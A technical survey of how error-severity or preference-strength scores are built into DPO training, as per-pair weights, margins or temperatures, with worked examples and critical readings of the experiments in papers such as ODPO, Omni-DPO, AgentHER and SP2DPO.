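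In a numerical version of their three-response example, the best response has a true reward of 2, the second-best 1 and the worst 0. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, in that order. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 1. Comparisons that the best response wins push $\theta$ down. But the model can favor the second-best response over the worst only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely.

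Gopalan and colleagues found that with 10 comparisons of each kind, DPO reaches $\theta = -0.43$, with an average reward of 1.17 and the best response ranked highest. With 50 comparisons between the second-best and the worst response and 5 of every other kind, $\theta$ is $+0.40$, the probability of the best response falls to 0.21, and the average reward falls to 0.895.

The same outcome follows from equal counts and a weight of 10 on the comparisons between the second-best and the worst response. Their formula, with $\beta = 1$ (which reproduces their figures), also gives the results for milder weights:

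| Best vs. second-best | Second-best vs. worst | Best vs. worst | $\theta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.07 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 1.25 |

A weight of 3, the top of the severity rubric, removes most of the gain from training. At weights above roughly 3.6, the model ranks the second-best response above the best. In the last row, where each weight equals the true reward difference in the pair, the average reward goes up. Weighting by preference strength therefore helps in this example, but it may not help with other models or datasets.

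In the row with a weight of 10, the probability of the worst response barely moved, from 0.33 to 0.32. Nearly all the change was probability moving from the best response to the second-best. This fits poorly with the intuition behind severity weighting, that putting more weight on pairs with a terrible rejected response will make terrible responses rarer.

The problem should be milder in large models than in this one-parameter model, but many projects train only a small set of added parameters (low-rank adapters, or LoRA), which limits what the model can express. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, that adds to the loss an adjustable offset for each response. It reached $\theta = -0.50$ with both the equal and the unequal counts. AuxDPO would presumably also be less sensitive to severity weights, which could be an advantage or a drawback.

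### Reward gaps as weights

Online DPO generates its own training data. In each round the model writes two responses to every prompt, a reward model scores them, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OPTune*, objected that this reduces two scores to a binary label, and multiplied the loss by

$$w = \sigma\big(\beta_2\,[\,r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\,]\big),$$

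where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta_2$ a scaling constant. This is a weight for preference strength, and a fairly mild one. The chosen response always has the higher score, so $w$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and no pair can count more than twice as much as another.

Chen and colleagues compared the weighted and the plain loss with the same learning rates, optimizer and length limits. They measured progress by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of Zephyr-7B-beta, a model trained with ordinary DPO, on 300 test prompts. The weighted version reached a given score sooner. The comparison isolates the weight in the loss, except that the two models write their own responses after the first round, so later differences also reflect different training data. Because the reward model picks the winner, the recorded order of a pair never varies, as in the case $p = 1$. The weight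 can then only change the speed of training, and a faster rise in the score is the effect one would hope for.

The same weight can shift the optimum if people pick the winners and the scores come from another source. Suppose $a$ scores $d$ points higher than $b$. The weight is $\sigma(\beta_2 d)$ when $a$ wins and $\sigma(-\beta_2 d)$ when it loses. Their ratio is $e^{\beta_2 d}$, so the optimal scaled gap becomes $\operatorname{logit} p + \beta_2 d$.

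A year later, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-DPO*, used a weight of this form, $\sigma(\eta(S_w - S_l))$. Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are quality scores from people, a strong model or a reward model, with higher meaning better (the reverse of severity), and $\eta$ is a scaling constant. They noticed that the model had often already learned the pairs with large quality differences, and that extra weight on those pairs led to overfitting. So they added a second weight that shrinks as the model learns a pair:

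$$w_{\text{perf}} = \Big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\,] - \tau\big)\Big]^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the model's log-probability of response $y$ divided by the response's length, which keeps long responses from dominating. $\tau$ is a fixed threshold, and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight falls. With $\gamma = 1$, a pair for which the sigmoid is 0.9 keeps a tenth of its loss. An earlier version that compared the model with the reference model on each pair, instead of using a fixed threshold, made training unstable. A third component counteracts likelihood displacement by raising the probability of a high-quality chosen response whenever that probability has dropped below its reference value.

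When Peng and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B, the full method won 23.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions, after a correction for answer length. Plain DPO won 15.5%, and SimPO, a variant without a reference model, won 19.4%. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, the three methods won 23.9%, 15.9% and 23.4%, respectively. These comparisons change all three components at once, so they don't isolate the quality weight's contribution. The loss curves with and without $w_{\text{perf}}$ isolate the effect of the difficulty weight, not the quality weight.

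### Failed agents and flawed solutions

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) attaches a severity weight to records of AI agents that failed at their tasks. Many failed attempts still accomplish a different task. In one example, an agent had to list a user's open issues on the software site GitLab that had gone 30 days without an update. It found 11 open issues, but none had gone that long without an update. AgentHER keeps the record and replaces the goal with one the agent did accomplish, "list all open issues assigned to me," plus their labels and dates.

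Here a language model or a set of keyword rules grades each failure from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more minor errors. The method discards records that score below 0.3, which have major errors such as invented observations or contradictory reasoning. Each remaining record's score becomes its weight, between 0.3 and 1.0 (0.82 for the GitLab record). This reversal makes sense because the flawed record becomes the chosen response, which the model learns to imitate. More severe errors should lower the weight on a chosen response but raise it on a rejected one.

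The pairs themselves are unusual. The chosen side is the record $\tau$ with the new goal $\hat g$, and the rejected side is the same record with the original goal $g$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid\hat g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid\hat g)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid g)}\right).$$

The pair therefore has one response and two prompts, so the normalizers $Z(\hat g)$ and $Z(g)$ differ and don't cancel. Deng and colleagues found the same problem in methods that pair one caption with two images. The loss omits the term $\beta[\log Z(\hat g) - \log Z(g)]$, and no choice of $w$ restores it.

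Ding tested the weighting with Qwen2.5-7B on 200 held-out tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The full method completed 26.5% of them. Setting $w = 1$ for every record lowered the rate to 25.0% and raised the share of new goals that human annotators judged invalid from 2.9% to 4.3%. A weight in the loss can't make a goal invalid, so the change must also have affected which records were used. The method discards records with $w$ below 0.3, so setting every weight to 1 also removes this filter, to which Ding attributes the 1.5-point difference. $w$ also scales the loss on the supervised fine-tuning data. A cleaner test would discard the same records as the full method and set the remaining weights to 1 in the DPO loss only.

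For mathematics, Lu and colleagues start from the raw weight described earlier, which adds a solution's wrongness, the model's lack of confidence and its perplexity. Three further steps tame it. They divide each raw weight by the average in its batch, then move the result 70% of the way toward 1, and finally clip it to the range from 0.5 to 2.0:

$$w_i = \mathrm{clip}\big(1 + 0.3\,(w_{\text{norm},i} - 1),\; 0.5,\; 2.0\big).$$

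The two equally wrong solutions from the earlier example had raw weights of 0.65 and 1.7. In a batch of just those two, the final weights are 0.87 and 1.13, so the ratio between them shrinks from 2.6 to 1.3. The lower clip never applies, because even a raw weight of zero gives a final weight of 0.7. A pair reaches the upper clip only if its raw weight is more than four times the batch average. Most pairs probably get a final weight close to 1. A pair's weight also depends on the other pairs in its batch, which are unrelated to the severity of its error.

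The experiments used three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the baseline, Lu and colleagues drew pairs at random, using only the correctness of the final answer, and weighted them equally. In their method, the verifier selected about 10,000 pairs whose rejected solutions were convincing but flawed, and the loss used the weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

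| Starting model | Test | No DPO | Random pairs, equal weights | Selected pairs, severity-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Fine-tuned on math solutions | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuned on math solutions | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| Math-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Math-Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

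The advantage over random pairs is consistent, at 1.6 to 3.0 points. But the two runs differ in both the pairs and the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The weights span a narrow range, so the selection of pairs seems the more likely cause, and Lu and colleagues also attribute the main benefit to it. A run with 0.3 replaced by 0 in their formula would make all the weights equal and show how much of the advantage comes from selection alone.

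### Testing the weight alone

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating a severity weight. They train models to describe how people in videos move their limbs. Experts have verified the chosen caption, and the rejected caption is a copy with one kind of error in one shot. The severity $\Delta S$ is 0.5 if the copy no longer specifies left or right, 1 if it omits a movement, 1.5 if it swaps left and right, and 2 if it invents an action. The pair weight is $1 + \alpha\,\Delta S$. The full method also has a margin, but one ablation uses the weight alone.

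Their overall score runs from −100 to 100. It gives credit for correct descriptions, nothing for omissions, and deducts points for false claims. Subtracting it from a version without deductions gives the size of the penalty for false claims:

| Model | Score, DPO | Score, weight only | Penalty, DPO | Penalty, weight only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.04 | 12.29 | 13.01 | 12.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.66 | 19.93 | 9.20 | 9.49 |
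| LLaVA-2-8B | 22.69 | 23.77 | 6.46 | 5.20 |

The score improved for all three models, but by only about a quarter of a point for two of them. On Qwen2.5 and LLaVA-2, the gain came from fewer or milder false claims, as intended. On Qwen3, the penalty grew slightly, and the gain came from more correct content.

Even in this ablation, turning the weight on does more than emphasize severe errors. It also strengthens the preference loss as a whole relative to a separate, unweighted term in the training loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the chosen caption. This happens because the smallest $\Delta S$ is 0.5, so any positive $\alpha$ makes every weight greater than 1. Adam can't cancel this change in the balance between the two terms.

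The same caution applies to *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains agents to operate phone apps according to a user's privacy preferences. Removing its weights for preference intensity while keeping the other new component lowered both the success rate and compliance with those preferences. This suggests that weighting helps, but switching to equal weights may also have changed the overall strength of the training signal.

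A control from *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) would separate the two effects. That experiment weighted single responses rather than DPO pairs. For each of four combinations of model and dataset, the researchers randomly shuffled the weights among responses to the same prompt, ten times. This kept the same set of weights but broke their link to human preference. The real weights increased the preference margin more than any of the 40 shuffled versions. The equivalent for severity weighting would be to shuffle the weights among the pairs. If the shuffled run did as well as the real one, the benefit would have come from the size or spread of the weights, not from the severity scores.

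## Severity as a required margin or a per-pair temperature

A pair weight multiplies the loss from outside the logistic function. A severity score can also go inside the function, where it changes the shape of the loss as well as its size. Developers can use the score to set a margin that they subtract from the scaled gap $\beta\Delta$, or to give each pair its own temperature $\beta$.

### A margin inside the loss

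Amini and colleagues proposed the margin version under the name DPO with an offset (ODPO). For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - m).$$

Setting $m = 0$ gives plain DPO. With $m = 3$, the scaled gap must reach 3 before the loss falls to 0.693, the value at which plain DPO starts. At $\beta = 0.1$, this requires an unscaled gap of 30. The requirement is soft because the loss keeps falling beyond that point and training may stop before reaching it.

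The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_m = -\,\beta\,\sigma(m - \beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta.$$

Like a weight, the margin changes the size of a pair's gradient and leaves its direction alone. But its effect grows during training. Compared with plain DPO, the margin multiplies the gradient by

$$\frac{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{\beta\Delta - m}}.$$

At a gap of zero this ratio is below 2, however large the margin. As the gap widens, it rises toward $e^m$, which is about 20 for $m = 3$. For a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, it is close to 1. The table compares the gradient factors for the child pair when its severity of 3 serves as a weight and as a margin ($\beta = 0.1$):

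| Gap $\Delta$ | Plain DPO | Weight 3 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| 30 | 0.0047 | 0.014 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 | 0.012 |

The weight has more effect early on, and the margin has more effect once the model already ranks the pair correctly.

Amini and colleagues derive this loss from a model of noisy judgment. Suppose a judge perceives each response's reward, $\beta u(y)$, plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the response that seems better. Call the two noisy rewards $R_w$ and $R_l$. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale follows a logistic distribution, so

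$$P(R_w - R_l > 0) = \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad P(R_w - R_l > m) = \sigma(\beta\Delta - m).$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The second, which ODPO maximizes, is the probability that the chosen response wins by more than $m$.

The probability that a response wins by more than $m$ is not quite the probability of the data, because annotators record that a response won or that it was "slightly better." *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) therefore treats margin losses as surrogates. A true likelihood for graded preferences would also have to specify where one grade ends and the next begins.

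### How a margin moves the optimum

Suppose again that annotators prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $p$, and let $z$ be the scaled gap between them. Let the margin be signed, so that it is $m$ when $a$ wins and $-m$ when $b$ wins. The expected loss is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(z - m) - (1-p)\log\sigma\big(-(z - m)\big).$$

This is the plain DPO loss with $z - m$ in place of $z$, so the minimum is at

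$$z = \operatorname{logit} p + m.$$

For $p = 0.7$, a margin of $m = 1$ raises the optimal scaled gap from 0.85 to 1.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the unscaled gap from 8.5 to 18.5. A symmetric pair weight leaves the optimum unchanged. A margin can also reverse the majority preference. If the 70% prefer the response with the more severe errors, so that $m = -1$, the optimal scaled gap is −0.15 and the model slightly favors the other response.

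Setting $m = \alpha[S(y_l) - S(y_w)]$ turns a severity score $S$ into a signed margin, where $\alpha$ converts severity points into units of reward. The loss is then identical to plain DPO with a reference model that multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{-\alpha S/\beta}$ and renormalizes, as if the original model had already been less likely to make severe errors. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, one severity point divides a response's unnormalized reference probability by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and three points divide it by about $10^{13}$. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore matters a great deal, because using rubric scores directly as margins has a drastic effect at this temperature.

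By the same formula, a signed margin of $\log(S_b/S_a)$ gives an optimum of $\operatorname{logit} p + \log(S_b/S_a)$, the same optimum that the previous section found for weighting each comparison by the loser's severity.

Many methods use margins that are never negative, whichever response wins. If annotators disagree, the two margins push the gap in opposite directions. If the vote is evenly split, the optimal scaled gap stays at zero. For $p = 0.7$ and $m = 1$ in both directions, it is 1.43 instead of 1.85. If everyone agrees, as with the bicycle captions, no finite gap is optimal with or without a margin, and the margin determines how large the gap grows before the gradient fades.

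### Earlier losses with error costs

The choice between a weight and a margin is older than language models. Structured prediction is the task of predicting objects with many parts, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence, where some wrong answers are much worse than others. Researchers training support vector machines on such tasks built the cost $C$ of a wrong answer into the loss in two ways. If $\delta$ is the lead of the correct answer's score over the wrong one's, the two losses are

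$$\text{margin rescaling: } \max(0,\, C - \delta), \qquad \text{slack rescaling: } C\,\max(0,\, 1 - \delta).$$

For an error of severity 3, margin rescaling penalizes the model until the correct answer leads by 3. Slack rescaling triples the standard hinge loss, which still reaches zero once the lead is 1. Replacing the hinge with the smooth logistic loss turns margin rescaling into DPO with a severity-dependent margin, and slack rescaling into weighted DPO with a fixed margin of 1.

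Gimpel and Smith's softmax-margin (2010) already had the smooth form. It adds the cost of each wrong answer to that answer's score before computing probabilities, so training has to lower the scores of answers with higher costs further. Amini and colleagues show that for two responses it reduces to $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - \text{cost})$. Costs in softmax-margin cannot be negative, so it matches ODPO only when the offset is zero or more.

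In 2023, Meta used graded margins to train the reward model for Llama 2. Its annotators marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure), and stronger grades led to larger margins between the two rewards. These grades measure preference strength, not error severity. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margins improved the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, especially on clearly different responses. However, a later comparison on reward models favored a weight over a margin.

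### The logarithmic offset in ODPO

ODPO sets the offset to $m = \alpha\log d$ rather than to $d$ itself, where $d$ is the difference between the two responses' reward scores and $\alpha = 1$ in the main experiments. A difference of 2 gives an offset of 0.69, a difference of 1 gives 0, and a difference of 0.1 gives −2.3. In the last case the loss starts at 0.095 instead of the 0.693 it would be without an offset, so training on the pair can reduce the loss only slightly.

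At the start of training, the gradient factor in ODPO is $\beta\sigma(\log d) = \beta d/(1+d)$. Plain DPO gives every pair a factor of $0.5\beta$. With the offset, a pair with $d = 2$ gets $0.67\beta$, a third more, and a pair with $d = 0.1$ gets $0.09\beta$, a reduction of more than four fifths. Later, when the gap is large, the offset multiplies the plain DPO gradient by roughly $e^m = d$, so ODPO with a logarithmic offset comes to resemble weighting each pair by its reward difference.

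In the sentiment experiment, a classifier scored each movie review. Reviews it judged negative received 1 minus the probability of "negative," for a score of at most 0.5. Reviews it judged positive received 1 plus the probability of "positive," for a score of at least 1.5. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is −0.69 or lower. Reviews with opposite sentiments differ by 1 to 2, so their offset is between 0 and 0.69. Amini and colleagues describe ODPO as requiring a larger separation for stronger preferences. This is true when pairs are compared with each other, but compared with plain DPO, the method mostly relaxes the separation required of weak pairs.

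The experiments, from 2024, used small models. For sentiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs. They tried 14 values of $\beta$ with two random seeds each, and plotted the probability of positive sentiment against the KL divergence from the reference model. ODPO accounted for 100%, 66% and 100% of the points on the frontier, meaning the runs that no other run beat on both measures. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.5, the averages were:

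| Pairs | KL, DPO | KL, ODPO | Reward, DPO | Reward, ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 7,500 | 4.13 | 3.09 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 32.32 | 18.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The second task was to make GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half and produced every point on the frontier. ODPO's advantage was smaller with 10,000 pairs, where it produced 57% of the points on the frontier.

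For summarization, the offset came from people's ratings of Reddit post summaries on a seven-point scale. Different ratings are at least one point apart, so this offset is never negative. Of the three experiments, this is the clearest test of a margin that requires more separation than plain DPO. GPT-4 compared the two models' summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures (a setting for the randomness of the output, unrelated to $\beta$). ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons at temperatures 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result differs clearly from an even split, which is weak support for the method.

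In two ablations on movie reviews, models whose offset used the logarithm of the difference reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. Models that used the raw difference, which is always positive, needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Consistent with the calculation above, much of the benefit seems to come from relaxing weak pairs rather than pushing strong ones further apart.

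In the second ablation, Amini and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 (plain DPO) to 1 on 7,500 pairs. Larger values gave higher rewards but also more divergence. This seems inconsistent with the table, where ODPO diverges less than DPO at the same dataset size and $\beta$. The confidence intervals for the two divergences overlap, so the offset's effect on divergence at this size is unclear. Alqahtani and colleagues tested severity more directly, using a severity margin on image descriptions, and found no consistent advantage over plain DPO.

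### Margins from the model's own ranking

Some methods compute the margin during training. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces $\gamma$-PO, which sets each pair's margin based on the gap the model already assigns to that pair. It raises the margin when the gap is large, treating the label as trustworthy, and lowers it when the gap is small, treating the pair as ambiguous. A penalty keeps the margins close to a uniform distribution, since otherwise the easiest way to reduce the loss would be to make them all very negative.

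Such a margin depends on difficulty, not severity, so a serious error that the model has trouble recognizing gets a lower margin than a trivial error that it recognizes easily. The margin also works against the shrinking factor in DPO by continuing to push pairs that the model has already separated. Peng and colleagues did the reverse in *Omni-DPO* by reducing the weight of learned pairs.

Sun and colleagues justify $\gamma$-PO by comparing it to label smoothing, which treats each label as having a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. They set the two losses equal, solve for $\varepsilon$, and conclude that ambiguous pairs receive more smoothing. But the derivation assumes that the change in margin is much smaller than the model's reward gap, which is false for ambiguous pairs because their gap is near zero. Also, for a correctly ranked pair, the formula gives a positive $\varepsilon$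 only if the margin increases, but $\gamma$-PO lowers the margin for ambiguous pairs.

The dynamic margin's experimental results are better than its theory. Sun and colleagues tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each preference pair, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses. Adding the dynamic margin to SimPO, which otherwise has one fixed margin, raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.1% to 39.0%, but its uncorrected rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.3%. Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The best and worst of five responses usually differ clearly, so these tests don't show how the method handles subtle but severe errors.

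### Margins from comparing pairs

Chittepu and colleagues instead derive margins by showing annotators two preference pairs and asking which preference is stronger. They don't ask for numerical severity scores because people often use rating scales inconsistently, even when they agree on which response is better. For the bicycle photograph, an annotator would say whether the correct caption is preferred more strongly over the caption that invents a child or over the one that gets the color wrong.

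The weaker pair's current scaled gap then becomes the margin for the stronger pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \mathrm{clip}(\beta\Delta_{\text{weak}},\, 0,\, M)\big).$$

If the color pair has a scaled gap of 2, the child pair gets a margin of 2. Training treats this margin as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. An early version was unstable, since gaps have no upper limit and each can raise another pair's margin. Chittepu and colleagues therefore cap the margin at $M$ and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

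They first simulated the annotations using the numerical scores in UltraFeedback and compared the method with others on Llama-3.2-3B. They paired preferences at random in the "random" version and matched each preference with two weaker ones in the "iterative" version.

| Training method | Win rate against plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 11.7 |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9 | 11.7 |
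| Score difference as margin | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Score difference as weight | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| Compared pairs, iterative | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| Compared pairs, random | 62.4 | 14.2 |

The random version did best, even though another method had access to the exact scores. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the comparisons for 5,000 pairs, the random version won 62.2% of the time against plain DPO, and the score-margin version won 56.9%. These win rates come from a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, which agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 test prompts.

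The margin may not account for all of the improvement. Strong preferences win more of the random comparisons, so they appear more often on the side that the model learns from. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to weighting by preference strength in addition to the margin. The iterative version removes that weighting, and its results are no better than those of the score margin. It classified 80.0% of held-out preferences correctly, against 71.1% for the random version, but it did better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones, which is the opposite of what severity weighting needs.

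### A temperature for each pair

The other way into the logistic function is to replace the shared $\beta$ with a value for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\sigma(\beta_i\Delta), \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i = -\,\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta.$$

Both responses in a pair have the same $\beta_i$, so the unknown normalizer $Z(x)$ still cancels. The temperature has two opposed effects. It multiplies the first step, whose factor is $\beta_i/2$. But the optimal scaled gap is still $\operatorname{logit} p$, so the optimal gap itself is

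$$\Delta^* = \frac{\operatorname{logit} p}{\beta_i},$$

which shrinks as $\beta_i$ grows. A high temperature makes the model learn a pair faster at first and separate it less in the end.

| | $\beta_i = 0.03$ | $\beta_i = 0.1$ | $\beta_i = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient factor at the start | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Optimal gap for $p = 0.7$ | 28 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Gap at which the factor falls to 0.01 | 23 | 22 | 11 |

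The last row matters for the bicycle pairs, which have no finite optimum. If updates become negligible once their factor falls below 0.01, raising the child pair's temperature from 0.1 to 0.3 halves its final gap. The higher temperature produces larger updates only until the gap reaches 6.9.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured both effects for a shared $\beta$. He trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, at four temperatures from 0.0005 to 0.01. The first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%, but the final KL divergence was highest at an intermediate value. It was 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at 0.01, and the model barely moved at the lowest setting. His explanation, which also underlies the last row of the table, is that training effectively stops when a pair's gradient falls below some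 threshold. He used plain gradient descent, and adaptive optimizers such as Adam hide part of the effect. But Adam rescales the update as a whole, so it can't cancel a difference in temperature between two pairs in the same batch.

The two effects help explain why researchers describe $\beta$ in contradictory ways. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) equates a larger $\beta$ with stronger pressure from the preferences. *MixDPO* (2026) treats it as the sensitivity of people's choices to a difference in reward, so a larger value means more decisive preferences. In the original derivation, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which suggests that a larger value should make training more conservative.

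### Higher temperatures for stronger preferences

*SP2DPO*, by He and colleagues, uses a teacher model's annotations to set each pair's temperature between 0.03 and 0.3. The method relies on the first effect. Pairs with a large and certain difference get a high temperature, so that clear failures of safety or factuality shape the model more than style does. He and colleagues associate low temperatures with staying closer to the reference model. That is true in the first training steps, but a lower temperature makes the optimal gap larger.

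They also prove that no fixed pair weight can reproduce a per-pair temperature. To imitate $\beta_i = 0.3$ in a run with a shared $\beta$ of 0.1, a weight would have to be 3 at a gap of 0, 1 at a gap of 6.9, and 0.06 at a gap of 20.

He and colleagues trained four models on the annotated UltraFeedback pairs. They compared their per-pair temperatures with random ones from the same range, and with plain DPO at the best of three shared temperatures (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). The default version combines the annotations from every teacher and prompt. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

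| Model | Before DPO | Random $\beta_i$ | Tuned DPO | Default version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68 | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default version beat random temperatures by 0.8 to 2.2 points on the three models tested with both, so the annotations seem to carry useful information. But it never beat a single well-chosen $\beta$. The best version beat that baseline on two models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points, but He and colleagues picked it separately for each model using the same test. They also tuned plain DPO on that test, but from only three settings, so its score is less likely to be inflated by chance.

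In practice, developers mainly benefit by not having to search for a good shared $\beta$, though they have to annotate every pair. The results provide little evidence about severe errors because, as He and colleagues point out, AlpacaEval 2 is not a comprehensive test of safety or factual accuracy.

### The same temperatures for the opposite reason

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, also use higher temperatures for pairs with a large difference, but to restrain them. In their view, obvious pairs invite overfitting and call for caution, while subtle pairs need a low temperature so that the model learns them at all. This argument relies on the second effect, the optimal gap. Their method sets one temperature per batch,

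$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\big[1 + k(\bar\Delta - \Delta_0)\big],$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap in the batch, $\Delta_0$ a threshold and $k$ a constant between 0 and 1. It also samples the pairs in each batch so as to favor those with a gap near $\Delta_0$.

In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) objects that one temperature can't suit a batch with both easy and hard pairs, that the sampling may throw away useful examples, and that the formula can give a negative temperature. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, $k = 0.6$, $\Delta_0 = 0$ and an average gap of −2, $\beta_{\text{batch}}$ is −0.02, and training would push the model toward the rejected response in every pair in the batch.

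Rho's alternative leaves $\beta$ alone and uses a pair weight that has a similar effect on the optimum. A reward model first estimates the reward difference $h = r(y_w) - r(y_l)$. For most pairs, the weight is

$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)},$$

where $c$ is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones. Suppose the reward model predicts that $a$ beats $b$ 70% of the time, and $c = 2$. A comparison that $a$ won then has weight 1.21, and one that $b$ won has weight 0.52. The weighted odds are $(0.7 \times 1.21)/(0.3 \times 0.52) \approx 5.4$, the square of the original odds. The optimal scaled gap doubles from 0.85 to 1.69, as it would in unscaled terms if $\beta$ were halved, but without a halving of the first step.

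The weight shifts the optimum mainly by discounting labels that contradict the reward model. In one of Rho's settings (a maximum $c$ of 2, with a threshold of 7 between small and large differences), a label that contradicts an estimated difference of 3 has a weight of 0.06. Labels that agree with the reward model gain at most about 21% when $c$ is at most 2.

The restraint on obvious pairs is much weaker. For those, Rho sets the weight of a contradicting label to 1 to keep training stable, and the optimum becomes $\log[\sigma(ch)/\sigma(-h)]$. With a true difference of 4 and $c = 0.6$, the optimum is 3.93, a reduction of only 0.07. This is consistent with Rho's ablation, in which most of the improvement came from amplifying subtle pairs.

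Rho tested the method on the very small model Gemma-3-270M, using 10,000 training pairs of movie reviews. A sentiment classifier gave each review a reward between −3 and 3, and simulated annotators chose between reviews based on these rewards plus Gumbel noise. In the high-quality dataset, the model had written both reviews in each pair. In the low-quality dataset, every pair included a real negative review. The medium-quality dataset mixed the two equally. The table gives the average reward.

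| Method | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| *β-DPO* | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| Margin Adaptive DPO | 2.23 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

These large improvements may come from a lower temperature overall rather than from adapting to each pair. True reward differences in this experiment can't exceed 6, so with the threshold of 7 that Rho used when varying $c$, nearly every pair should count as subtle, and the method pushes almost all of them toward a larger gap. A lower shared $\beta$ would do something similar, but Rho kept plain DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ throughout while tuning the other two methods for each dataset. A comparison with plain DPO at $\beta = 0.025$ or $0.05$ would help separate the two effects.

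*SP2DPO* and *β-DPO* both assign high temperatures to large differences, but *SP2DPO* does so to emphasize those pairs and *β-DPO* to limit their influence. A developer who wants severe errors to count for more faces the same ambiguity, because raising the temperature of the child pair speeds up its first steps, while lowering it widens the final gap. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss that removes the first effect and keeps the same optimum. For per-pair temperatures, a pair weight proportional to $1/\beta_i$ would do this by giving every pair the same initial gradient factor. A positive margin enlarges both the first step and the final gap, so it avoids the conflict.

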